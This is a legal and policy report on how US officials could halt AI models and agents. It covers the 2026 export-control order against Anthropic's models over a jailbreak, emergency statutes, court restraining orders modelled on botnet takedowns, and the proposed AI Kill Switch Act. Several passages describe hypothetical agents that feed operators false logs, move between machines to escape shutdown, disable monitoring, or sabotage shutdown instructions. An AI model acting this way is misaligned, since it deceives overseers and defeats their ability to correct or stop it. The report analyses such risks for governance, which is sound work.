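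| What was the evidence? | The government gave only verbal evidence | The government made its own assessment of the risk |
| Why only these models? | Applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases | No other model reached the level of Mythos |

The Commerce Department never published the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent one. Bloomberg obtained the text and published it on 16 June. Neither the government's assessment nor the Amazon report appears to be public.

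The reason for the order is uncertain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists three reasons that the press had reported: a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fears of unauthorised Chinese access, and general concern about cyber attacks. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the fears about Chinese access to an incident from weeks before. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

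The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. The company tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Moussouris agreed that the report did not justify an export control. Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within Commerce, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But this evidence all comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose, and officials may have had classified evidence. They could also argue that even a harmless demonstration proved that someone could get past the safeguards.

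### How an is-informed letter works

The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice from Commerce that a named company needs an export licence for a stated activity. Commerce gets this power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The letter takes effect when the company receives it, whereas Commerce normally has to publish a new rule before it restricts an export, often after asking for comments.

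Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop chip makers from selling to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

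In the text that Bloomberg published, Lutnick cited a regulation on "military-intelligence" uses by people from a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, since the order applied equally to Canadians and Lutnick did not name any military use that the models made possible.

He also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the provision sets out. They also asked what evidence he had relied on and what would persuade him to lift the controls. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require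 one. Commerce would send an ordinary licence application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it does not have to send them an is-informed letter.

The most basic doubt is whether anyone had exported anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This clearly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Customers send questions and get answers but never see the weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought the rules did not already cover it.

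Commerce could reply in two ways. The first is that access might give away the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The second, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that the answers themselves could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But that would justify restricting certain answers more easily than banning all foreign use.

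### Who could review the order

No court ruled on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

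A ruling might have been hard to get anyway. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts usually use to review whether a federal agency acted reasonably. A company can still claim that an order is unconstitutional or that the statute doesn't allow it at all, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials had too little evidence.

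Anthropic did not sue. thezvi guesses that it would probably have won if a judge had considered the substance of the case, but that suing would have ended any chance of a political settlement. When a company faces that choice, a legally doubtful order can be almost as effective as a sound one.

### The argument over the order

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It still wants Congress to let officials block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days before the letter. Under his proposal, a third-party assessment would come before any block, and companies would be protected from political favouritism.

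Sacks, giving the government's case, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a grave weakness in the model, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He presented the export control as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access. thezvi thinks the order was absurd on the facts, but agrees that Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards.

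That is a strong point in an emergency, because officials who believe a system is dangerous can't always wait to win a technical argument with its developer. Here, though, they waited hours for an answer and then imposed controls that lasted two and a half weeks. Urgency could explain what they did on the evening of 12 June, but it poorly explains why they had published no reasons by the end of the month.

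Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, criticises the procedure more than the result. She would give a company written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and a way to appeal, so that officials could not order a shutdown "on verbal claims". Following the way security researchers report software flaws, the government would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and take stronger steps only if the fix failed. Those steps could stop short of a full shutdown. As evidence, she cites the settlement, under which Mythos first came back for about 100 vetted US institutions.

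Maldonado's procedure would have suited the Fable case, in which nobody had reported an attack, but an agent already breaking into hospitals could continue throughout the period allowed for a fix. She makes an exception for "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but many live incidents would be too urgent for her procedure without being catastrophic. Officials could handle these by sending written reasons with the order and hearing the appeal afterwards.

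She also wants officials to show that the dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. That test makes sense for a model as a whole but less sense for a single running agent, which can do harm through the accounts it has broken into even if its model is ordinary.

### Export controls and a single agent

The same Commerce power would be fast enough to serve as a quarantine order. Anthropic cut off Fable less than five hours after receiving the letter, and seems to have spent much of that time in talks with officials. Commerce could also write to several developers on the same evening.

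However, this power depends on a foreign recipient. If the retailer and its staff are American and its agent runs on a server in Ohio, the agent exports nothing by paying forged invoices. Commerce could still make the developer withdraw the model from foreigners, as it did in June, and count on the developer being unable to tell which users are foreign. That would stop the agent, along with everything else that uses the model. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the June controls could apply to automated tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model, and advised them to find every such connection.

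If a foreign group ran the agent, Commerce could send a narrower letter requiring the developer to obtain a licence before serving that one customer, much as it has done with chip buyers. The developer would then need to recognise the customer, who might be using a stolen American account. The letter would also do little about the host, since Commerce has treated cloud services like server rental as outside the rules.

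### Three emergency statutes

Lawyers looking for a broader power usually consider three older statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities. The Defense Production Act gives the government first claim on what private industry makes.

| Power | Trigger | What it covers | How fast |
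|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | The president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Property and dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The same day, if a suitable emergency is already in force |
| Section 706 | For wires and cables, the president proclaims a war or threat of war | Closing or taking over communications facilities | The same day in law, but no president has tried it on the internet |
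| Defense Production Act | The order is needed for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | Hours at best |

IEEPA comes closest of the three to authorizing a cross-platform order. In 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over cyber attacks from abroad, and his successors have kept it in force, so the Treasury can freeze a foreign hacker's property without a new declaration, a court order or advance warning. Every American company must then stop dealing with that person. If the forged invoices came from a known criminal group abroad that ran its own agent, one Treasury decision would bind the developer, the host and the bank.

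To impose sanctions, the Treasury has to name a person or a piece of property, and it usually spends weeks preparing the evidence. It can save time by freezing property while it investigates, but it still needs to know whose property it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went unidentified for a week and then turned out to belong to an American company, so the sanctions for foreign hackers would not have applied.

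IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", such as books, films and news. A model's answers might qualify for this exception, according to Harvard Law Review. In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on the exception when he stopped the Trump administration from removing the video app TikTok from American app stores, hours before the ban was due to start. A payment instruction would be harder to describe as information than a video, so the exception might not protect an agent that steals money.

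Section 706 looks like the closest thing to a kill switch in US law, which has alarmed civil liberties groups. It dates from 1934, and Congress extended it to wire communication in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president's power over radio applies in more situations than the power over wire, including a "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The government could therefore find it easier to shut down a mobile phone network than a fibre-optic cable, although agents in data centres depend mostly on cables.

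A foreign state's use of an agent in an armed attack might justify a proclamation of a threat of war, but a commercial agent that had gone wrong would not. Even with a proclamation, it is unclear whether a data centre counts as a "facility or station for wire communication". Closing one would disconnect all of its customers, and the government would owe its owners compensation.

The Defense Production Act was written to secure the production of goods. Its best-known power lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. Even in an emergency, the Commerce Department's rules give the company at least six hours to accept or reject such an order. Officials could perhaps use a second power, over the allocation of services and facilities, to direct a host's computing capacity away from an agent. Commerce's rules allow directives that require a company to refrain from an action,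 but no court has approved using them to disconnect a customer. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

The act would be more useful for tasks related to a shutdown. The government could require a cloud company to give priority to a hospital that had lost its systems, and a company that complied would not be liable to other customers for the resulting delays. The act also lets officials demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on the training of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

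### What the June order and the Accord leave out

Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick sent his letter. The order deals with the security of advanced AI, but the arrangement it tells agencies to set up is voluntary and gives them no power to stop an AI system. Under the arrangement, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release.

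Perez found that the order recognises the risks of AI agents but does not name anyone who may halt one. Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The firmest provision on stopping anything directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the harm and requires a person to prosecute.

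Officials have nevertheless treated the voluntary arrangement almost as a duty. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that they complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, though Perez notes that this rested on voluntary agreements.

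Pressure of this kind can be quick, and it might work on a developer that wants to protect a release. It would be much less effective against a small host that has no dealings with the White House and doesn't need its approval.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the executive no new powers. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might discover that a company has no way of stopping its own agents, but the Accord does not allow a federal official to order a company to stop one. It also does not bind the thousands of hosts and deployers that never signed.

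### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. A day later, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reported that Trump had not yet said what powers the force would have.

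The Super Intelligence Force's first task is to write a report recommending what role the federal government should play. It has 120 days, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The force is also due to examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better "using existing authorities", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That wording suggests coordinating powers that agencies already have.

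Its four leaders have few such powers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which gives him information about foreign attackers but no general authority over American companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. The other two are a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. Neither the commerce secretary, who sent the June letter, nor the homeland security secretary, whose department includes CISA, is among the four. The force could still help in an incident if it got all of these officials on one call, since Clayton reports directly to the president and his chief of staff.

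### Cutting the network or the power

If officials can't make anyone switch off an agent, they might try to isolate the building it runs in. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concluded that if a system escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state American officials could lawfully cut the building's electricity fast enough.

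They set out six responses in order of increasing severity: monitoring the agent, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility, cutting its network connections and cutting its power. The first four depend on the developer, the deployer or a host. Officials would need the last two only if those companies could not or would not act, or if an agent had deceived them.

Cutting a data centre off from the network can be difficult because it may be connected through several telecommunications companies and internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to each other. Officials would have to get all of them to disconnect it, because a single remaining connection would keep the agent online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for compelling this as "ill-suited, untested, or both", and section 706 fits that description.

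Cutting off electricity has different problems. Officials first have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so it could be at any of a large number of small sites. If the building loses its grid connection, it may keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events.

The federal law on grid emergencies would help only in unusual cases. Once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing, the energy secretary can give power companies orders without a hearing, provided the orders are necessary to protect the grid or restore its reliability. An agent's attack on power stations might qualify as such an emergency. Theft from hospitals would not, so the secretary could not give the agent's electricity supplier an emergency order.

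In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, and nobody has a complete list of the credentials the agent has created. The incident falls short of an apocalypse, in which officials might simply ignore the law.

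Even here, the data centre's operator could disconnect the rented machines without waiting for an official, so officials would mainly need to cut power from outside if the operator refused or couldn't be reached. The paper acknowledges that cutting power also fails if the agent can move to other machines faster than officials can issue an order. If the operator refuses, the realistic route, according to the paper, is through the courts. But a judge would want evidence, and in the paper's example the agent has been giving the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

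## What a court can order within hours

A US federal judge can order a developer, a deployer and a host to stop an agent. The order doesn't require a foreign threat, and the companies can be in any sector. No US agency has such broad power over private companies. But a judge can act only after somebody files a lawsuit.

The fastest order is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which lasts for days while the judge prepares to hear both sides. A preliminary injunction usually follows that hearing and can last until the lawsuit ends.

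### Getting an order without the other side

Anyone with a legal claim of their own can apply for an order. In the invoice example, the retailer or its bank could sue the thieves. The Justice Department can sue under federal statutes against fraud and the interception of communications. A security researcher who has only noticed the agent has no claim and would have to persuade one of the others to sue.

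Judges normally hear both sides before ordering anything, but Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets them issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) *ex parte*, after hearing only the applicant. According to a law firm's summary, Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, the applicant must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm will happen before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the other side and explain why the court should not require notice. In cybercrime cases, the usual reason is that a warned attacker would move to new servers or destroy evidence.

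A temporary restraining order (TRO) issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a computer-crime case against unknown defendants, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a TRO on 30 May and a week later extended it to 27 June, the full 28 days. The other side can ask the judge to cancel a TRO on two days' notice to the applicant, or less if the judge allows. A private applicant normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government does not.

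An order binds the defendants, their staff and their agents. Under the text of the rule published by EDRM, an organisation that sets standards for electronic evidence, it also binds anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who has actual notice of it. This group matters most for a quarantine, because the host and the model's developer will often have no part in the dispute. *CloudFlare Enjoined From Aiding Infringers* (Hartline, 2015) describes a case over the music site Grooveshark in which a judge rejected CloudFlare's argument that its service was too passive to count. But judges do not assume they have this power. In a 2023 case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona told the plaintiffs to explain what authority the court had over NameCheap, a domain registrar they had not sued, before it granted part of their request.

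Applicants therefore often also cite the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court noted that the help took little effort, and closing one customer's account should take little effort too.

In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission told a federal judge in California that a hosting company was serving criminals. The judge ordered the company's data centres and network providers to disconnect its servers immediately, without warning it. The order bound several companies at once, as a quarantine order would need to, but it took the whole hosting company offline.

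### The four-part test

To decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge applies the test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), and most federal courts apply the same test to a TRO. In that case, an environmental group wanted limits on the Navy's sonar training off California because sonar can harm whales. Lower courts had imposed limits partly because irreparable harm was possible. The Supreme Court ruled that irreparable harm had to be likely, and that even if it was, the Navy's need to train outweighed the group's interests.

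| What the applicant must show | How it might apply to the agent paying forged invoices |
|---|---|
| It will probably win the lawsuit | Easy against the thieves, harder against a host that has broken no law |
| It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order | Lost money often fails this part, because a court can award it later, but money sent to untraceable thieves may qualify |
| The balance of hardship favours it | Stopping one agent costs the retailer little, while stopping a shared server could hurt many others |
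| The order is in the public interest | Preventing fraud is, unless the cutoff disrupts something like a hospital |

The Justice Department has an easier task in fraud cases because the statute lets a judge act to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury" to a class of victims.

Waiting too long can ruin an application for a temporary restraining order (TRO). In July 2026, three days before a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images was due to take effect, xAI asked a judge to block it. Techdirt reported that the judge refused a TRO mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested the harm was not immediate. A company that watched an agent for weeks before going to court might be refused for the same reason.

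### The Coreflood precedent

The closest precedent for stopping software on many strangers' computers is the 2011 Coreflood case. Coreflood was a malicious program that recorded what people typed, including bank passwords. It also made their computers part of a botnet, a network that criminals controlled through their servers. The Department of Justice said that Coreflood had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Hundreds of thousands were still infected when the department went to court.

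The government asked to replace the Coreflood servers with its own, so that whenever an infected computer made its regular request for instructions, it would receive a command to stop. Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because the malware kept collecting passwords when it got no reply.

Prosecutors in Connecticut filed a complaint against 13 unknown defendants on 11 April, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The judge granted a temporary restraining order on 12 April. On the same day, the government seized five command servers and started two substitutes that sent infected computers a command to stop running the Coreflood malware. The non-profit Internet Systems Consortium hosted the substitutes. Prosecutors emailed the court papers to the defendants' last known addresses the next day, but nobody contested the order.

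The command stopped Coreflood only until the infected computer restarted and the program tried to run again. The substitute servers had to keep sending the command, so the government needed an order that lasted longer than a temporary restraining order. The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 25 April.

The 2011 *Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut allowed the servers to send the stop command only to computers reasonably determined to be in the United States. Officials could keep only each computer's internet address, its network port, and the date and time of its request. The Justice Department also let owners opt out and promised not to look at files on their computers. The FBI had successfully tested a command to remove Coreflood, but the department would use it only with the owner's written consent.

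This caution made sense because the infected computers included those of hospitals, airports, banks and a police department. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still called the operation "extremely sketchy". The judge found that the need to protect the public made it impractical to get a warrant for every computer. Since December 2016, judges have been able to issue a single warrant for remote access to infected computers in many parts of the country, and the FBI has relied on such warrants in later operations.

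By 22 April, requests from infected US computers had fallen by nearly 90%, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to stop a data leak. But requests from abroad also fell by more than 75%, even though those computers never received the stop command. Most of the fall probably came from measures that worked everywhere. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies caught up with it. The stop command gave victims time to clean up their computers, which makes it a good model for a quarantine.

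### How quickly later takedowns worked

The more recent takedown of Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords and payment details, needed far more companies. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to mid-May 2025. It filed its case in a federal court in Georgia on 13 May. By 21 May, Microsoft and its partners had seized, suspended or blocked about 2,300 domains, and Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre had helped suspend servers in their regions.

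The result was announced eight days after the application, but Lumma's operators moved faster. On 19 May the Justice Department seized two websites where their customers logged in, and by the next day the operators had told customers about three new ones. The department seized those on 21 May. If people could move their customers in a day, an agent with stolen credentials could probably move itself much faster.

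Judges themselves can act sooner. For Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, the government applied for an order on 4 April 2017, and a judge in Alaska signed the *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2017) the next day. The FBI started blocking the botnet's domains on 8 April, a day after Spanish police arrested the man accused of running it.

These figures exclude preparation, which often takes much longer. On 29 November 2016 a court in Pennsylvania granted a TRO against the operators of Avalanche, a network that criminals used to distribute malware. Police and prosecutors from 30 countries acted against the network the next day, but investigators had worked on the case for more than four years. They would not have that long to prepare if an AI agent were already emptying accounts.

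### When the target is an AI agent

An applicant can sue without knowing who runs the agent. An agent is not a legal person, so the defendant has to be whoever runs it, but the applicant can name an unknown operator as John Doe. In the Avalanche case, the court's *Preliminary Injunction* named the defendants only as "flux" and "flux2". English judges also allow this. In 2017 the High Court in London froze the assets of "persons unknown" who had hijacked a company's email and sent false payment instructions to its bank.

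Describing the target is harder. A US order must state in reasonable detail what each recipient has to do, so "stop the agent wherever it runs" would probably be too vague.

The legal claim is also harder to make when an agent uses a legitimate account, because the account's owner may have given it permission. Coreflood had no permission to be on anyone's computer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. She barred Perplexity from using Comet "or any other AI agent" in password-protected parts of Amazon's systems.

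The reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity would help a platform that wants to remove an agent. It would be less useful to the bank if the agent paid forged invoices through a service that welcomed its business, and the bank would have to base its claim on fraud instead. The injunction also took four months, and the judge then suspended it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer stay.

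A US court may not be able to reach a foreign host at all if it has no staff or assets in the United States. Coreflood's domains show a partial way around this. The injunction listed 15 domains, some sold by registrars in Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore. But the registries, which keep the master records for endings such as .com, were all in Virginia and could redirect the domains themselves. Estonia also seized several older Coreflood servers within the week, following a formal treaty request, according to an FBI agent's sworn statement (Neumiller (2011), in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*).

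An agent on a foreign server may have a similar link to the United States if it uses a US developer's model. The agent's program queries the model for its next step, much as computers infected with Coreflood contacted its servers for instructions. A court could order the developer to refuse those queries, and nobody would have to send commands to a stranger's machine. The order would not stop the agent if its program switched to an open-weight model on the same foreign server.

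Telling the agent itself to stop would be less reliable. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explained that Coreflood accepted the government's commands because it was old and did not check their source. Newer botnets check the source, and a well-designed agent should too.

### What courts have ordered so far

No court appears to have ordered an AI agent or its host to stop in an emergency. In the nearest case, a judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to cut off one user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). A woman had asked for the temporary restraining order because her ex-boyfriend, who had used ChatGPT to harass her, was about to leave custody. OpenAI had agreed to suspend his accounts, but she said it had once banned him and then let him back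 the next day. The order's main practical effect was probably to stop OpenAI from reinstating him again.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, asked whether it mattered that the user was not a party to the case and could not assert his free speech rights. An honest business could have a similar complaint if a court ordered a developer to cut off the business's agent without hearing from the business.

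Two other cases from 2026 are less like a quarantine because neither is aimed at an agent that is already causing harm. In June a New York judge barred an alleged Chinese crime group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

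### Whether courts are the realistic route

Colgan and colleagues argue that courts are the realistic route if companies refuse to act. This seems right for the United States. A judge can bind a developer, a host and a bank in one order, and can fine any of them for contempt if they ignore it. An order also helps a host that is willing to act but fears its customer will sue, because the host can say it had no choice.

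Colgan and colleagues concede that an order against a data centre's operator "would take time", though courts can act quickly when the lawyers are ready. In March 2025 lawyers for five Venezuelan detainees sued in Washington shortly after 1 a.m. on a Saturday, and the judge temporarily barred their deportation before 10 a.m. But even nine hours would be far too long for an agent that makes a payment every few seconds. The judge also needs sworn evidence, which somebody has to collect and explain while the agent is still running.

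A court is more likely to act in time when an incident lasts longer. An order on the second day of the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, could have limited it. Hugging Face could have sued a John Doe and asked the judge to bind Modal, the cloud host the attack came from. It would first have had to trace the attack to Modal, which might well have helped without an order.

Courts can also keep an agent running. DigiCert's customer used a temporary restraining order to delay a cutoff, and a retailer that thought its agent was harmless could try the same. Judges may later have to review an agency's stop order, which is a different task from issuing one.

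A court is therefore a poor choice for ordering the first disconnection, but a good one for dealing with a company that still refuses the next morning or wants to reconnect an agent too soon. Prosecutors could save some of those hours by drafting an order and a sworn statement in advance, with blanks for the account and the host, but they would still have to wake a judge.

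## Proposed laws that would name a decision-maker

A US judge can stop an agent only if somebody sues, and the Commerce Department can use its export controls only if a foreigner would receive the technology. Several bills proposed in 2026 would instead let an official order an AI company to stop a system. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

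None of these proposals appears to have become law. In late November, Rubenstein (2026) was still writing in *The Myth of Inevitability* about what the states should do unless Congress acted on AI. According to Perez, H.R. 9917 went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity with Moran as its only cosponsor. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

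### What H.R. 9917 would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but would not need their agreement. Both are sensible choices because Commerce has staff who test AI models and the intelligence agencies may know who is behind an attack. The bill has no exception for urgent cases, so all three offices would need someone available at all hours.

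The company that receives an order has to carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. An order could go only to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It lets outsiders use that system through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
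- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. The set of companies that must obey could therefore grow or shrink without another vote in Congress.

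Each of these companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down completely. Each would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary had identified as a risk. This last measure is close to a quarantine order, because the Secretary could name one account without affecting the model's other users.

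The department would also have to consider basing its rules on a graduated set of measures, such as slowing a model's responses, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In an opinion piece published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu presents this as a firm sequence, promising to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". Under the proposed law itself, an order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the Secretary wouldn't have to try a milder measure first. That is probably an advantage in a fast-moving incident.

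The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
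- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

### After the order

The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how it has been running). It must also tell users about the order where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. That check might have found the model version that OpenAI overlooked in its July shutdown.

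The duty to notify users could backfire if a criminal is running the agent, because learning of the order gives them a reason to move the agent to another model. Judges issue orders without notice for this reason. The bill allows for this problem only by requiring the company to notify users "to the extent practicable".

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident to the department | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
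| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A company could wait a week for an answer from the Secretary, the same official who gave the order. But the bill doesn't seem to require the company to ask the Secretary before going to court. The case would go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit), and federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it.

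Only the company that received the order can use either route, so a retailer whose agent the developer cut off by mistake could not, even though it would suffer most of the loss. Unlike Australia's law, the bill does not expressly protect companies that comply, so if the retailer sued the developer, the developer would have to argue that the order excused its actions.

A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so it could hardly afford to refuse. But the department must give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. To make a company act sooner, the department would have to ask the Attorney General to go to court.

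The penalties also have a gap. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause presumably exists to spare companies that make small paperwork mistakes. Read literally, it might also spare a company whose shutdown tool missed a copy of a dangerous model and left it running.

Perez criticises the bill for setting neither a time limit on the order nor conditions for restarting the system. A company that fixed the fault on the third day would have to persuade the Secretary or the court to let it resume, and the bill gives them no standard for deciding.

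### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary has to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Perez objects that the Secretary can therefore respond only to a completed incident, not to imminent harm. That criticism is fair for the trigger based on deaths and damage. If an agent were emptying bank accounts and no other trigger applied, the Secretary would have to wait until the losses reached $100 million.

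The other three triggers are about the system's behaviour and don't require harm. An agent that disables a monitoring tool meets the definition immediately, so the Secretary could act before it does any damage. The power would therefore often be available earlier than Perez suggests. It would still come too late if an official had good evidence that an agent was about to attack a hospital but the agent had not yet misbehaved.

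Under the bill's text, what a model could do is not enough to justify an order. The jailbreak that led to the June export controls would probably not have supported one, because a user who tricks a model into writing harmful code has not lost control of it. Public descriptions of the bill tend to make the power sound wider. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes shutting down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models "that the government deems too dangerous".

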